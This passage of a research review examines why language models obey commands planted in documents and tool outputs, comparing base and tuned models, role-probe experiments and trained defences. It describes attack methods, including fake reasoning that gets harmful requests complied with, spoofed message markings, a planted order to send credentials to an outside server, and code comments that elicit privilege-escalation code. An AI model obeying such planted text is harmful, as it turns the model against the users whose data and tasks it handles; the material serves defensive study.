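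Larger base versions of Llama 2 did worse on injected questions than smaller ones when the prompt contained no solved example. Accuracy also fell with size, to a similar degree, on questions without an injection, so the injected command cannot be the whole cause. When the prompt included one solved translation, accuracy on injected questions rose with size, or dipped slightly before recovering.

The genre hypothesis can explain why one example makes such a difference, since a pair of matching sentences in two languages makes the text look like a list of translations. But the prompts in the Inverse Scaling Prize contained several examples and an explicit warning, and performance still worsened as models got larger. Either examples do not protect against injection in general, or the two scores measure different things.

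The models also tended to answer questions in English even without an instruction to do so. Averaged over all models, accuracy in translating from German into English was 90% without the injection and 63% with it. From English into German, it was 73% and 49%. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model knows best. That would fit claim A, since a model trained mostly on English text would have learned the link between questions and answers mainly in English. But translating from English also means writing in a language the model knows less well, which could make translating harder than answering.

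Counting question marks is a crude measure. Without a solved example, Llama 2 often repeated the English question unchanged, which counted as a successful translation. Some T5 models output only blank space, which counted as a failure. The study also used a single wording for the attack, so we can't tell how much the results depend on it.

### A base model tuned for one task

Jatmo, the defence by Piet and colleagues, relies on the opposite assumption, that only instruction tuning teaches a model to obey. They tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's base model davinci-002 for each of seven tasks, such as translating into French or summarising news. For each copy, they used at most 400 examples, with outputs written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The examples contained no instructions, not even the one describing the task.

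Piet and colleagues attacked these models with ten prompts from a public competition and three hand-written ones for each task. They placed each prompt at the start, in the middle and at the end of the input. An attack succeeded if the model output one particular word and nothing else. They report an average success rate of 87% against GPT-3.5-Turbo and under 0.5% against the tuned base models, using the most effective attack for each task and position. Against the tuned models, the attack succeeded on only two of 23,400 inputs.

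The strict criterion doesn't explain the low rate. Piet and colleagues read the outputs for 3,900 attacked news articles and found only four partial successes, two of them mostly nonsense.

The comparison still exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of model. Piet and colleagues chose the ten competition prompts for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so other prompts may work better on a tuned base model. GPT-3.5-Turbo also received its task and the data as a single string, while the tuned models received only the data, which left an order to disregard earlier instructions with nothing to refer to.

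A more serious gap is that Piet and colleagues did not attack davinci-002 before tuning it. Without that result, we can't tell whether the base model already lacked a tendency to follow injected instructions or the tuning suppressed one. The low success rate doesn't settle the question, because the genre hypothesis predicts it too. Piet and colleagues noticed that the translation model was unstable when they sampled its output with more randomness. They suspected it was switching between its new task and ordinary text completion.

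In the attack that worked, against the model that summarised reviews, the planted text was much longer than the rest of the input. We would expect this if an attack has to outweigh the evidence that the input is a set of reviews, but two successes are far too few to establish a pattern.

### The Galway re-test

Suri and McCrae, at the University of Galway, repeated the experiment with stronger attacks. They used HOUYI, a framework that combines and varies parts of an attack to find versions that work. They tuned three base models and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same 1,500 examples, each consisting of three reviews of beauty products and a summary by GPT-3.5.

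One type of attack was an instruction to add a certain word at the end of the summary, and the other was a question about the current date. The second column of the table shows how closely the models' summaries matched reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tuned model | Match with reference summaries | Added the word | Gave the date | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
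| Llama-2-7B | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Roughly 10% to 25% of the attacks succeeded against models without instruction tuning, even after the models had been trained on a single task that involved no instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models cannot follow instructions at all.

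The test used only 72 prompts for each type of attack. Llama 2's average corresponds to 16 successes in 144 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 17%. The real uncertainty is larger because many prompts were variations on one another.

The scoring was also looser than Piet and colleagues'. For the date attack, Suri and McCrae looked for anything resembling a date or for words such as "current date", so a model that only repeated part of the attack could have been counted as obeying it. They report no rate for reviews without an attack, which would have shown how often these cues appear by chance.

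GPT-3.5-Turbo is hard to compare fairly with the base models. Suri and McCrae list it at 175 billion parameters, 25 times the size of their largest base model. It also wrote the summaries in the training data, which helps to explain its high match score. Suri and McCrae tuned the smaller models with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, tuned in the same way, would have been a much better comparison.

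Even so, the baseline is a control that the original experiment lacked. Narrow tuning did not protect a model that already had instruction tuning, so the other models' low rates must also depend on the starting model. The relevant difference could be its lack of instruction tuning, its size or its general ability.

Suri and McCrae attribute the successes to the tutorials and how-to pages in pretraining data, but they did not examine or vary the data. Their description of the failures is more informative. Attacks containing programming terms and formatting often made a model abandon the summary and write irrelevant code. This resembles what claim B predicts, since cues for a different kind of document changed the kind of text that followed. However, writing irrelevant code is not obeying a command, and Suri and McCrae don't say how often models wrote such code.

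### Base and chat versions of the same model

A matched pair of models gives a fairer comparison because both members have the same architecture, size and pretraining. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested four base and six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including three such pairs. They gave the models 700 unfinished web applications, each with a comment asking for code that would create a security weakness.

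The base models produced vulnerable code in 86.5% of cases on average and the tuned models in 84.5%. On ordinary programming tasks, the rate was between 1.7% and 5.1%. The base version had the higher rate in all three pairs, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. Munir and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is already present after pretraining and does not require instruction tuning.

That conclusion holds for carrying out requests written in comments, but the experiment is a poor test of injection. Every prompt told the model to complete all the parts marked by such comments, so a model that did so was doing its assigned task. The ordinary programming tasks also offered fewer opportunities to write insecure code, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge. The results are good evidence for claim A in a setting that suits a base model, but they don't show that a base model follows a comment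 when its task is, for instance, to describe the program.

In Wen and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the system prompt restricted the model to questions about one company's products, and the attacks were commands to do something else. Given identical prompts, the base version of Qwen3-4B complied with 65% of the attacks and the instruction-tuned version with 28%.

This contradicts the strong form of the instruction-tuning account. But it is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary web text, because Qwen3 is recent enough that its pretraining data may contain instructions and responses. The attacks were also in the user's turn. There is no particular reason to expect a base model to rank a system prompt above a later user request, so its high rate is not very surprising.

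Post-training reduced obedience by more than half, although it had appeared to increase obedience in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The most likely reason is that tuning in 2022 mainly rewarded helpful responses to requests, while newer chat models also learn to keep to a system prompt.

Studies of misleading statements also suggest that tuning changes an existing sensitivity. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) found that added context changed the answers of the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 more than those of the base versions. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found that four base models already gave false information different weight depending on the role it appeared to come from. Instruction tuning changed the ranking of those roles, making the models more susceptible to false information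 from the user. These results are only suggestive, because believing a false statement is a different failure from obeying a command.

### Tendency or ability

Larger models might follow more embedded commands only because they are better at carrying them out. A model that can't name the seven dwarves will fail to list them on command, even if it tends to follow embedded commands. On this explanation, the downturn in the Inverse Scaling Prize results reflects growing competence, and pretraining contributes nothing specific to injection.

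Ability can explain why the failure appears only above a certain size. But a large model can also copy the sentence, which is easier than listing dwarves and is what the prompt asks for, so something else must make it more likely to carry out the command. McKenzie and colleagues group the task with others in which larger models rely on patterns from pretraining over the instructions in the prompt. In one of these, the prompt asks for a famous quotation with an unusual ending, and the model gives the usual one. A request followed by its fulfilment could be a similar pattern, though much more general than a famous quotation.

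If only ability matters, equally able models should be about equally vulnerable. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared models that performed at least 90% of harmless tasks correctly. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 42.5% on the one with 14 billion, and 27.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. The larger Qwen model ran with compressed parameters, which may have affected its result. Still, the gap between the two families is much bigger than the gap between the two Qwen sizes, so ability and size leave much of the variation unexplained.

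Results from real web pages also count against a simple link between model size and vulnerability. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), small models followed 4.2% of the injections, large ones 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed-source ones 0.6%. Developers probably train larger and commercial models more thoroughly against attacks, which would hide any effect of ability. These figures show that a more capable chat model is not necessarily more vulnerable, but they are not evidence about base models.

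Among the three base models in the Galway re-test, those that wrote better summaries were more vulnerable to injection. The best summariser, Qwen1.5-4B, was the easiest to attack, although Llama 2 was larger. This favours the ability explanation, but with only three models the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The evidence is also mixed on whether instruction tuning amplifies the tendency. GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-total failure suggests that it can, given how rarely the narrowly tuned base models obeyed. But Munir and colleagues found no increase in any of their three pairs, and tuning reduced the tendency in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A more useful question is what a particular tuning dataset rewards. Response tuning showed that training on answers alone makes a model more likely to respond to requests in general, but tuning that also includes requests the model should ignore can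 make it less likely to respond to some of them.

A direct test would be to run the same attacks on successive pretraining checkpoints of an open model and count how often each one carries out the embedded command. Researchers could also give each checkpoint the same commands as ordinary tasks. If obedience to embedded commands rose only as fast as success on the ordinary tasks, improving ability would be enough to explain the trend. If it rose much later or much faster, the model would have to be learning something about when to obey.

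### The same command in different documents

These tests all bear mainly on claim A. A test of claim B has to vary the kind of document while keeping the command and the user's task the same, because the task determines whether a sentence is a command. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The line is part of the material if the user has asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the model to carry out the document's instructions.

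Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, including whether the source is trusted, whether the command is visible to the user and whether it is related to the topic of the user's request. The dimensions do not include the kind of document. They applied the scheme to nine benchmarks and found that 13% of the possible pairs of categories never occurred. A benchmark can therefore contain thousands of attacks without testing the effect of genre.

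A few experiments come closer. Wen and colleagues placed commands inside text that looked like an extract from a knowledge base, and Qwen3-4B complied in 150 of 600 cases (25%). When the commands appeared in what looked like a support ticket, it complied in 44 of 60 (73%). Claim B would predict a difference of this size, since a support ticket normally contains a request and a knowledge base normally contains information. But the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, and Wen and colleagues draw no general conclusion from the comparison.

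*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gave models the same page in different formats. Across 13 models, injections worked 3.9% of the time when the page was plain text, 1.1% when it was HTML or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when it was the server's raw response. According to the paper, plain text removes the cues in the page's code, so the command looks like ordinary content. That is close to an effect of genre, since code and prose are different kinds of document. But a command is also harder to find among thousands of lines of code, and the experiment does not distinguish a model that read the command and treated it as data from one that overlooked it.

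*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicts between instructions in 50 scenarios, giving each instruction either by itself or inside a realistic text, such as a file or a page of notes. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss followed the developer's instruction between 76% and 85% of the time when the instructions stood alone, and between 46% and 70% when they were inside longer texts. But across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the surrounding text made the model more likely to follow the developer's instruction in 10 and less likely in 6. The texts also added length and extra content, so the kind of document may not have caused these differences.

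Munir and colleagues give a single example, which they do not count among their results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write code that would let users give themselves administrator rights, but wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. The change of document made the difference, or perhaps the change in wording that came with it.

The best-controlled experiment uses harmful advice rather than embedded commands. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into a prompt, then asked unrelated questions to see whether the model gave misaligned answers. The same advice, word for word, appeared either as earlier responses for the model to continue from or as extracts from documents to consult. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice on each of two topics.

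With Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the advice as earlier responses raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for advice on extreme sports, compared with presenting it as documents, where the rate stayed below 1%. Pairs of questions and answers had no effect when a label described them as bad examples or as other people's cases, so the effect depended on whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue, not on the layout. A mechanism that only copied earlier patterns would not be so sensitive to a label.

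This is good evidence that the apparent purpose of a text can determine how it affects a chat model. It supports claim B only by analogy, since none of the advice was a command. The two versions also differed in who seemed to be speaking, because the earlier responses looked like the model's own. The largest effects came when Liu and colleagues added an explicit request to continue in the same style, which raised the rate for the documents from 0% to 68.0%. With that request, the model was following an instruction as well as inferring what kind of text it was reading.

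The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, about a third of Gemini's, and several other commercial and open models showed none. If obedience to embedded commands varies in the same way, claim B may be true of some chat models and false of others. The obedience would then be hard to attribute to pretraining alone, since all of these models learned from large amounts of web text.

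Nobody seems to have run the simple experiment of inserting the same command into recipes, worksheets, forum threads, manuals and news reports of similar length, while keeping the command's position, the tool tag and the request for a summary constant. Researchers would need about 200 different documents of each kind to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20% in how often a model obeys the command. They could test base models, narrowly tuned models and chat models, and wouldn't need to train any that already exist.

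## Internal measurements: how models represent who is speaking

When a chat model obeys a command planted in a web page, its output does not show whether it mistook the command for one from the user. Researchers have therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every token. Ye and colleagues used activations to measure which role the model assigns to a passage. Wen and colleagues looked for the layers at which changing the activations stops a model from obeying.

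### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a vector h, often with thousands of entries. For each possible answer r, the probe computes a weighted sum of these entries, then turns the sums into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ over s of exp(w_s · h + b_s)

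Researchers fit the probe's weights w and constants b on examples whose answers they know, without changing the language model. If the probe then gets new examples right, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to extract.

A probe can find information in a layer that the model doesn't use, since later layers may ignore much of what an earlier layer contains. A probe may also have learned something other than the property it was trained to detect. In ordinary chats, the text inside user tags is also written in the style of users, so a probe trained on chats to recognise the user tag might really be recognising short, informal questions.

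### Probes trained on tags alone

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, wrapped in different tags: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. A probe can therefore tell the copies apart only by how the tag changes the words' activations. They excluded the activations of the tags themselves and added random filler so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position.

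For each token, the probe outputs a probability for every role. A high user score means the token's activations resemble those of web text inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags. The table gives each kind of text's probe score for its original role.

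| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers, answer score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The scores barely changed without tags, although a probe that had learned only the effect of tags should then have had no signal to detect. When everything was inside user tags, the reasoning had a user score of only 2%. Writing in the style of the model's reasoning apparently shifts the activations in the same direction as the reasoning tag does, and a contradictory tag does little to shift them back.

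User-style text inside tool tags is the closest match to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues tested it on 200 conversations with four open models. The text's user score ranged from 84% to almost 100% with the correct tags, and from 76% to 88% with tool tags. Its tool score never exceeded 20%. Tool tags lowered the user score in gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%, for example, a much smaller drop than would be expected if the model reliably tracked where text came from. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones.

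Position, like style, is a misleading cue. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a prompt had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

These percentages do not measure the model's confidence, because the probe has to divide its probability among the roles it was trained on, and chat text is unlike the web passages in its training data. The results show that the true source has little weight in the directions these probes use, but it may still be represented elsewhere in the activations. A probe trained on deliberately mismatched styles and tags might find it.

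### From perceived role to obedience

To connect role scores with behaviour, Ye and colleagues tested an attack that adds fake reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to a harmful request. Six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of 313 requests on average when the fake reasoning was added, compared with at most 4% when asked directly or attacked with standard jailbreaks. Absurd justifications (60%) worked about as well as plausible ones (63%), which suggests that the models did not assess the argument as they would assess someone else's.

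The researchers then had another model rewrite each piece of fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the fake text's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%.

For the attacks on gpt-oss-20b, turning the clipped sentences into standard prose lowered the success rate to 26%. Replacing a single common two-word phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing only the pronouns lowered it to 58%.

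Across all 626 attempts, with and without the style, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the scores do not predict success well among attacks of the same style, as charlescye, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged in comments on an online forum. Most of the correlation must therefore come from the contrast between the original and rewritten texts, which differ in many ways.

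The agent experiment is better controlled because the command never changed. Gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send private credentials to an outside server. Ye and colleagues put the command inside 212 framings. Some stated who was speaking, some imitated the formatting of other chat systems, and others gave no sign of a role. The researchers measured the user score of the command's words, leaving out the framing. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

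User scores might simply reflect whether a framing claimed to come from the user. To check this, the researchers fitted a formula that includes the claimed role:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 (if the framing claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

For a framing that attributes the command to the assistant, both bracketed terms are zero. Raising the user score from 0.2 to 0.6 then raises the predicted success rate from 28% to 81%, so the score strongly predicts obedience even when the claimed role is fixed. At a given score, attributing the command to the user instead of the assistant still multiplies the odds of success by 2.3. Either the probe misses part of how the model assigns roles, or the claim also affects obedience in some other way.

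### Does role confusion cause obedience?

Researchers usually show that an internal state causes a behaviour by changing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes. According to charlescye, steering the model along the probe directions gave good results at first, but the results were not robust. On this account, the probes detect a consequence of the model's role judgement rather than the judgement itself.

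The causal argument therefore relies on the framings, much as economists vary something that influences a cause when they cannot control the cause directly. The score comes before the output, so obedience cannot have caused it. A hidden third factor could explain the link only if it responded to both real role tags and false claims about the role, and also influenced obedience. In charlescye's view, any realistic factor that does all this is either the role itself or a component of it.

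The method is valid only if the framing affects obedience solely through the perceived role. But inserting a piece of chat into an encyclopedia page also changes what kind of document it is. The inferred genre could meet all three of charlescye's conditions, since both real tags and false claims can make a passage look like part of a request to an assistant. The agent trials are good evidence that cues around a command change how the model interprets it, but they do not distinguish confusion about the speaker from claim B.

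### Asking models who spoke

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models misjudge the speaker. They gave models a conversation, picked out a few words and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained text copied from several speakers. In another, the text was random web prose with fake markings between messages.

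Fake markings misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markings. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style dominates may therefore not hold for every model, though attackers can write fake markings too.

Edelman and colleagues also compared how often models carried out malicious tasks when the user requested them and when the requests were planted in a tool's output. The planted requests imitated both a user's style and the markings between messages. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the user requested them and 47.8% when the requests were planted. The figures were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, and 65.5% and 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Comparing the two rates separates a model's willingness to do a task from its judgement about who is asking. However, the attacker in this test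 could insert any characters into the tool's output, whereas some real tools filter them.

When two open models were asked about the source of a tool message, they attributed part of it to someone other than the tool only if that part was an injection they had obeyed. This is some of the best evidence that misjudging the speaker plays a part in these attacks. But when the injection also told Gemma 4 31B to attribute the whole message to the tool, the model almost always did. So a model's stated answer about the source can differ from whatever guides its actions.

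Probes handled these cases better. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, which have no style. These probes separated clean tool outputs from successful injections almost perfectly, even when the injections told the model to misreport the source. They also did better than probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, which were trained on single messages. These findings make it less likely that the earlier results came from a peculiarity of the web passages.

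### Where compliance is settled

Wen and colleagues' customer-service experiment seems to be evidence against a failure to detect the attacks. A classifier could detect them from the first layer, but swapping in the internal state from runs that resisted the attack made a difference only in late layers.

The late effect also appears in prompts that led Qwen3-4B to obey on some runs and resist on others, so differences between prompts do not fully explain it. For these prompts, inserting the average resisting state at layer 24 of 36 raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%, while inserting the average obeying state barely changed it, to 54%. Eight of the 2,560 directions were enough to produce most of the effect.

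When Wen and colleagues disguised attack words by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, a detector at the first layer caught 13% of the attacks, while one at layer 24 caught all of them. The first layer therefore seems to register mainly vocabulary rather than who wrote the text.

Most of the relevant signal reaches layer 24 from earlier layers, so the decision probably isn't made there either. Replacing the full state at layer 24 reversed over 90% of cases, while replacing only the output of the layer's attention component, or only that of its other main component, reversed 21% each.

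The researchers also changed the state only at the last token of the prompt. Attention brings information from the rest of the prompt into that token layer by layer, so later layers could overwrite a change made at an early one. The model may have assigned a role to the command's own words long before layer 24 without this experiment detecting it.

The pattern is weaker in the systems that matter most for prompt injection. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the intervention reversed at most 21% of cases. In tests with agents using tools, Wen and colleagues could detect perfectly whether a tool's output contained an attack, but were much less accurate at predicting whether the agent would obey it (0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, where 0.5 is chance). No replacement at a single token worked better than a random one. They suggest that whether an agent obeys is determined over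 several steps.

### Misperception and a later decision

These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues. A model could misidentify the speaker in its early layers and use that mistaken role in later layers to decide whether to obey. Most of Wen and colleagues' attacks came from the user, so attributing them to the user was correct. The model failed to give the system prompt priority over the user, which is a different error from mistaking a web page for the user.

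Perceived roles may still affect which instruction a model follows when the system and user instructions conflict. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts with such conflicts. Predictions of which instruction the model would follow scored 0.74 when based on the ratio of system score to user score, and 0.59 when based on prompt length.

A model that misperceives who is speaking does not always obey. In an earlier test of agents, Ye and colleagues planted a plain command without fake reasoning, and every model except gpt-oss-20b obeyed it at most 2% of the time. They attribute this to the models having memorised what common attacks look like. If that is right, a model may mistake a command for the user's and still refuse because the request looks suspicious. That refusal comes after the model has misjudged the speaker, and a new kind of request could fail to trigger it.

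*Readable Before Actionable* comes closest to measuring both steps in the same models. It used probes to classify commands as instructions to carry out ("Execute this request") or material to process ("Summarize this note"). Quotation marks were arranged across the 1,440 prompts so that they could not be used to predict the answer. The probes scored 0.92 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

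These models register the difference when the user's words make it explicit. That is compatible with their neglecting a tag, because pretraining and post-training both reward models for using cues like the wording of a request.

The researchers then computed the direction in Qwen's activations that separates commands from data. In recordings of agents under attack, a model's position along this direction distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with a score of 0.84 at layer 24. Moving the activations along it lowered attack success from 46% to 26% on simple artificial tasks. On more realistic attacks, the same intervention left the success rate near its original 35%, while moving activations along a direction computed from successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21%. As in charlescye's steering attempts, changing an internal signal that predicts obedience was a poor way to control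 it.

Altering the activations of the planted text at layer 20, using the direction derived from successful and failed attacks, reduced the attack success rate against Qwen from 84% to 28%. The same change at random places in the prompt had almost no effect. How the model represents the command while reading it therefore affects whether the attack succeeds. But the direction could contain anything that differs between successful and failed attacks, so the result doesn't show that perceived role causes the effect.

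A more decisive test would change only the role the model assigns to the command's words, in an early layer, and then let the model continue. If obedience fell sharply, that would support the view that the model obeys because it misperceives the role. If the role scores changed but obedience didn't, the later decision to obey would have to be the main cause. This test requires a direction that reliably changes the model's role judgement, which researchers don't yet have.

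### What the probes mean for claim B

Inferring a speaker from style is much like inferring a genre from wording, since both the speaker and the genre are unstated and both affect what should come next. If "user message" and "tool output" count as genres, Ye and colleagues have shown much of what claim B requires. Their scores also roughly fit the Bayesian picture, since each cue in the framing shifts the odds that a command is genuine.

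But counting roles as genres makes claim B almost the same as the role account. Adding role probes to the worksheet test would help to separate the two. If a model asked to summarise a worksheet solved the last exercise instead, and the probes gave that exercise a low user score, genre would have changed the model's behaviour without role confusion. If the model solved only exercises with high user scores, genre would explain little that the role account doesn't.

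The probes also do not show when models learned to infer roles from style, because Ye and colleagues probed only models that had been through post-training. Some of the links they found between style and role almost certainly formed during that stage. Web text contains little of the clipped prose in which reasoning models reason, and models develop it mainly through reinforcement learning. In gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning score even depended on whether a space preceded the first word. The model's chat format puts reasoning directly after a tag, with no space, and the model could hardly have learned from ordinary web pages that a missing space indicates private reasoning.

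The link between an early position and the system role probably has the same origin, since chat formats put the system prompt first. Pretraining may have contributed, because the opening of a document often shapes what follows. User style is much more likely to come from pretraining, since a model that predicts web text well has to distinguish the person asking from the person answering.

In the forum comments, charlescye suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining and that this makes it hard to override. Pretraining data now includes chatbot conversations, sometimes with their markings, according to the same comments. A model may therefore have learned something about the user and assistant roles before any instruction tuning, though the comments include no experiment to support either suggestion.

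Edelman and colleagues simulated the whole training sequence with a two-layer transformer and artificial conversations. In the pretraining stage, 90% of the conversations had no labels or boundaries between messages. They then tuned the model on properly tagged conversations. After this stage, it handled normal conversations almost perfectly, but it still relied on content to identify the speaker and made mistakes when a tool message contained user-like tokens. Further training against such messages fixed that error, but the model then relied on the markings between messages and made mistakes when those markings were faked.

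This fits the idea that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to infer who is speaking from content. But the tuning data could have produced the same tendency, because style and tags agreed there too, so a model could have predicted well using either. Repeating the experiment with labels on all the pretraining conversations would show whether the tendency depends on those labels being missing. Commercial models also rely on different cues even though they were all trained on large amounts of web text, which suggests that later training matters.

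### Base models and checkpoints

The next step is to probe models before post-training. Two of the studies above include a base model, but neither compares style with tags. Wen and colleagues found that a first-layer probe perfectly separated attacks from ordinary questions in both the base and chat versions of Qwen3-4B. They conclude that pretraining builds the representation of an attack. But the first layer depends heavily on vocabulary, so the result may show only that the base model distinguishes words typical of attacks from words typical of customer questions.

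The result in *Readable Before Actionable* comes closer to supporting claim B. With the same plain formatting, probes separated commands to carry out from commands to process with a score of 0.91 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 in the chat version. The base model apparently already represents much of this distinction. However, the comparison used only 120 examples for each version, and Qwen's pretraining data may include instructions and responses. The paper cautions that the comparison doesn't show when in training the representation arose.

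Ye and colleagues' method does not transfer directly to a base model, which has not learned what the tags mean. Researchers could instead train probes on identical passages wrapped in plain-text labels, such as "Question" and "Answer", and then apply the probes to forum threads without labels. They could also take the user direction from a chat model and check whether user-style text stands out along it in the matching base model. If it did, post-training would have attached the user tag to something the model had already learned. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because post-training may have moved the direction.

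Running role probes on checkpoints saved during training would show when the link between style and role forms. No published study appears to have done this through pretraining, although the open OLMo models make it possible. The most useful study would compare how strongly each checkpoint links style to role with how often it obeys embedded commands. If the link formed early and obedience rose with it, the case for an origin in pretraining would be much stronger. If the link appeared only during instruction tuning, models might still infer speakers from style, but their vulnerability to prompt injection would not be a product of pretraining.

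Chatbot conversations in the training data would confound the result, so the talkie models, which were trained on old books, would be a useful check. Letters and printed dialogues from before 1931 contain plenty of requests and replies, but no users, tools or assistants in the modern sense. If probes trained on typed labels in talkie's untuned model also responded to the style of unlabelled requests, the model must have learned the link between label and style from ordinary writing.

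## Evidence from defences: what post-training can and cannot fix

Claim C holds that post-training can make prompt injection rarer but cannot remove it. This could be wrong even if the weakness arises because models learn from ordinary writing to infer who is speaking, since developers might still be able to train it away. The most direct evidence comes from the results of several teams that have trained defences into models.

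The significance of a low attack success rate depends on the type of attack. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the target model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tests wordings against the defended model and keeps improving them. If training has removed the weakness, both kinds should fail. If it has only lowered the prior odds that a planted command is meant for the model, as in the earlier numerical example, static attacks should fail, but adaptive attackers should succeed by finding stronger cues.

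A successful adaptive attack supports C's conclusion but not its reasoning. Attackers can also fool image classifiers, which never learned to follow instructions from web text, by optimising tiny changes to the pixels. Optimised attacks may therefore work because of something common to neural networks.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages the most authority, user messages less, and text from tools the least. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

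The training data included both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to give the response to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing examples, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant misleading commands in search results.

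The trained model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including commands in the output of tools other than a browser. When asked to translate into Spanish a text that contained an instruction to output a function call, the original model followed the instruction, while the trained model translated it.

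After this training, the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested it only on fixed sets of attacks and expected powerful adversarial attacks to still work. Later research has refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily.

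This training could have taught the model to use the role tag as a signal of source, or to recognise text that reads like an attack. The training data are consistent with both possibilities, because the planted commands always arrived in lower-ranked messages.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that even ordinary chat data teaches models to trust higher-ranked roles, because the assistants in it nearly always follow the system message. If models do learn to trust the tags that mark these roles, an attacker's text gains more influence when software mistakenly wraps it in a privileged tag.

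### Separate channels for prompt and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a trick on early payphones. The telephone network sent control signals as tones over the same line as the voice, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone on a toy whistle. Telephone companies eventually solved the problem by sending control signals separately.

StruQ has the application submit its prompt and its data separately. A program then joins them, using reserved tokens to mark where each part begins, and deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an attacker cannot write a real marker. But the model still receives a single sequence of tokens, and it can learn what the markers mean only through training.

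Chen and colleagues tuned the base models Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on a standard instruction dataset, leaving half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also added an instruction, but put fake markers and a fake response before it, as if the first task were already finished. The training target was always the response to the real prompt.

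They then attacked the models on 208 tasks, mostly by ending the data with an order to print "Hacked!". The table shows how often selected attacks succeeded against models trained with StruQ and against the same models given ordinary instruction tuning instead.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary tuning | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary tuning | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
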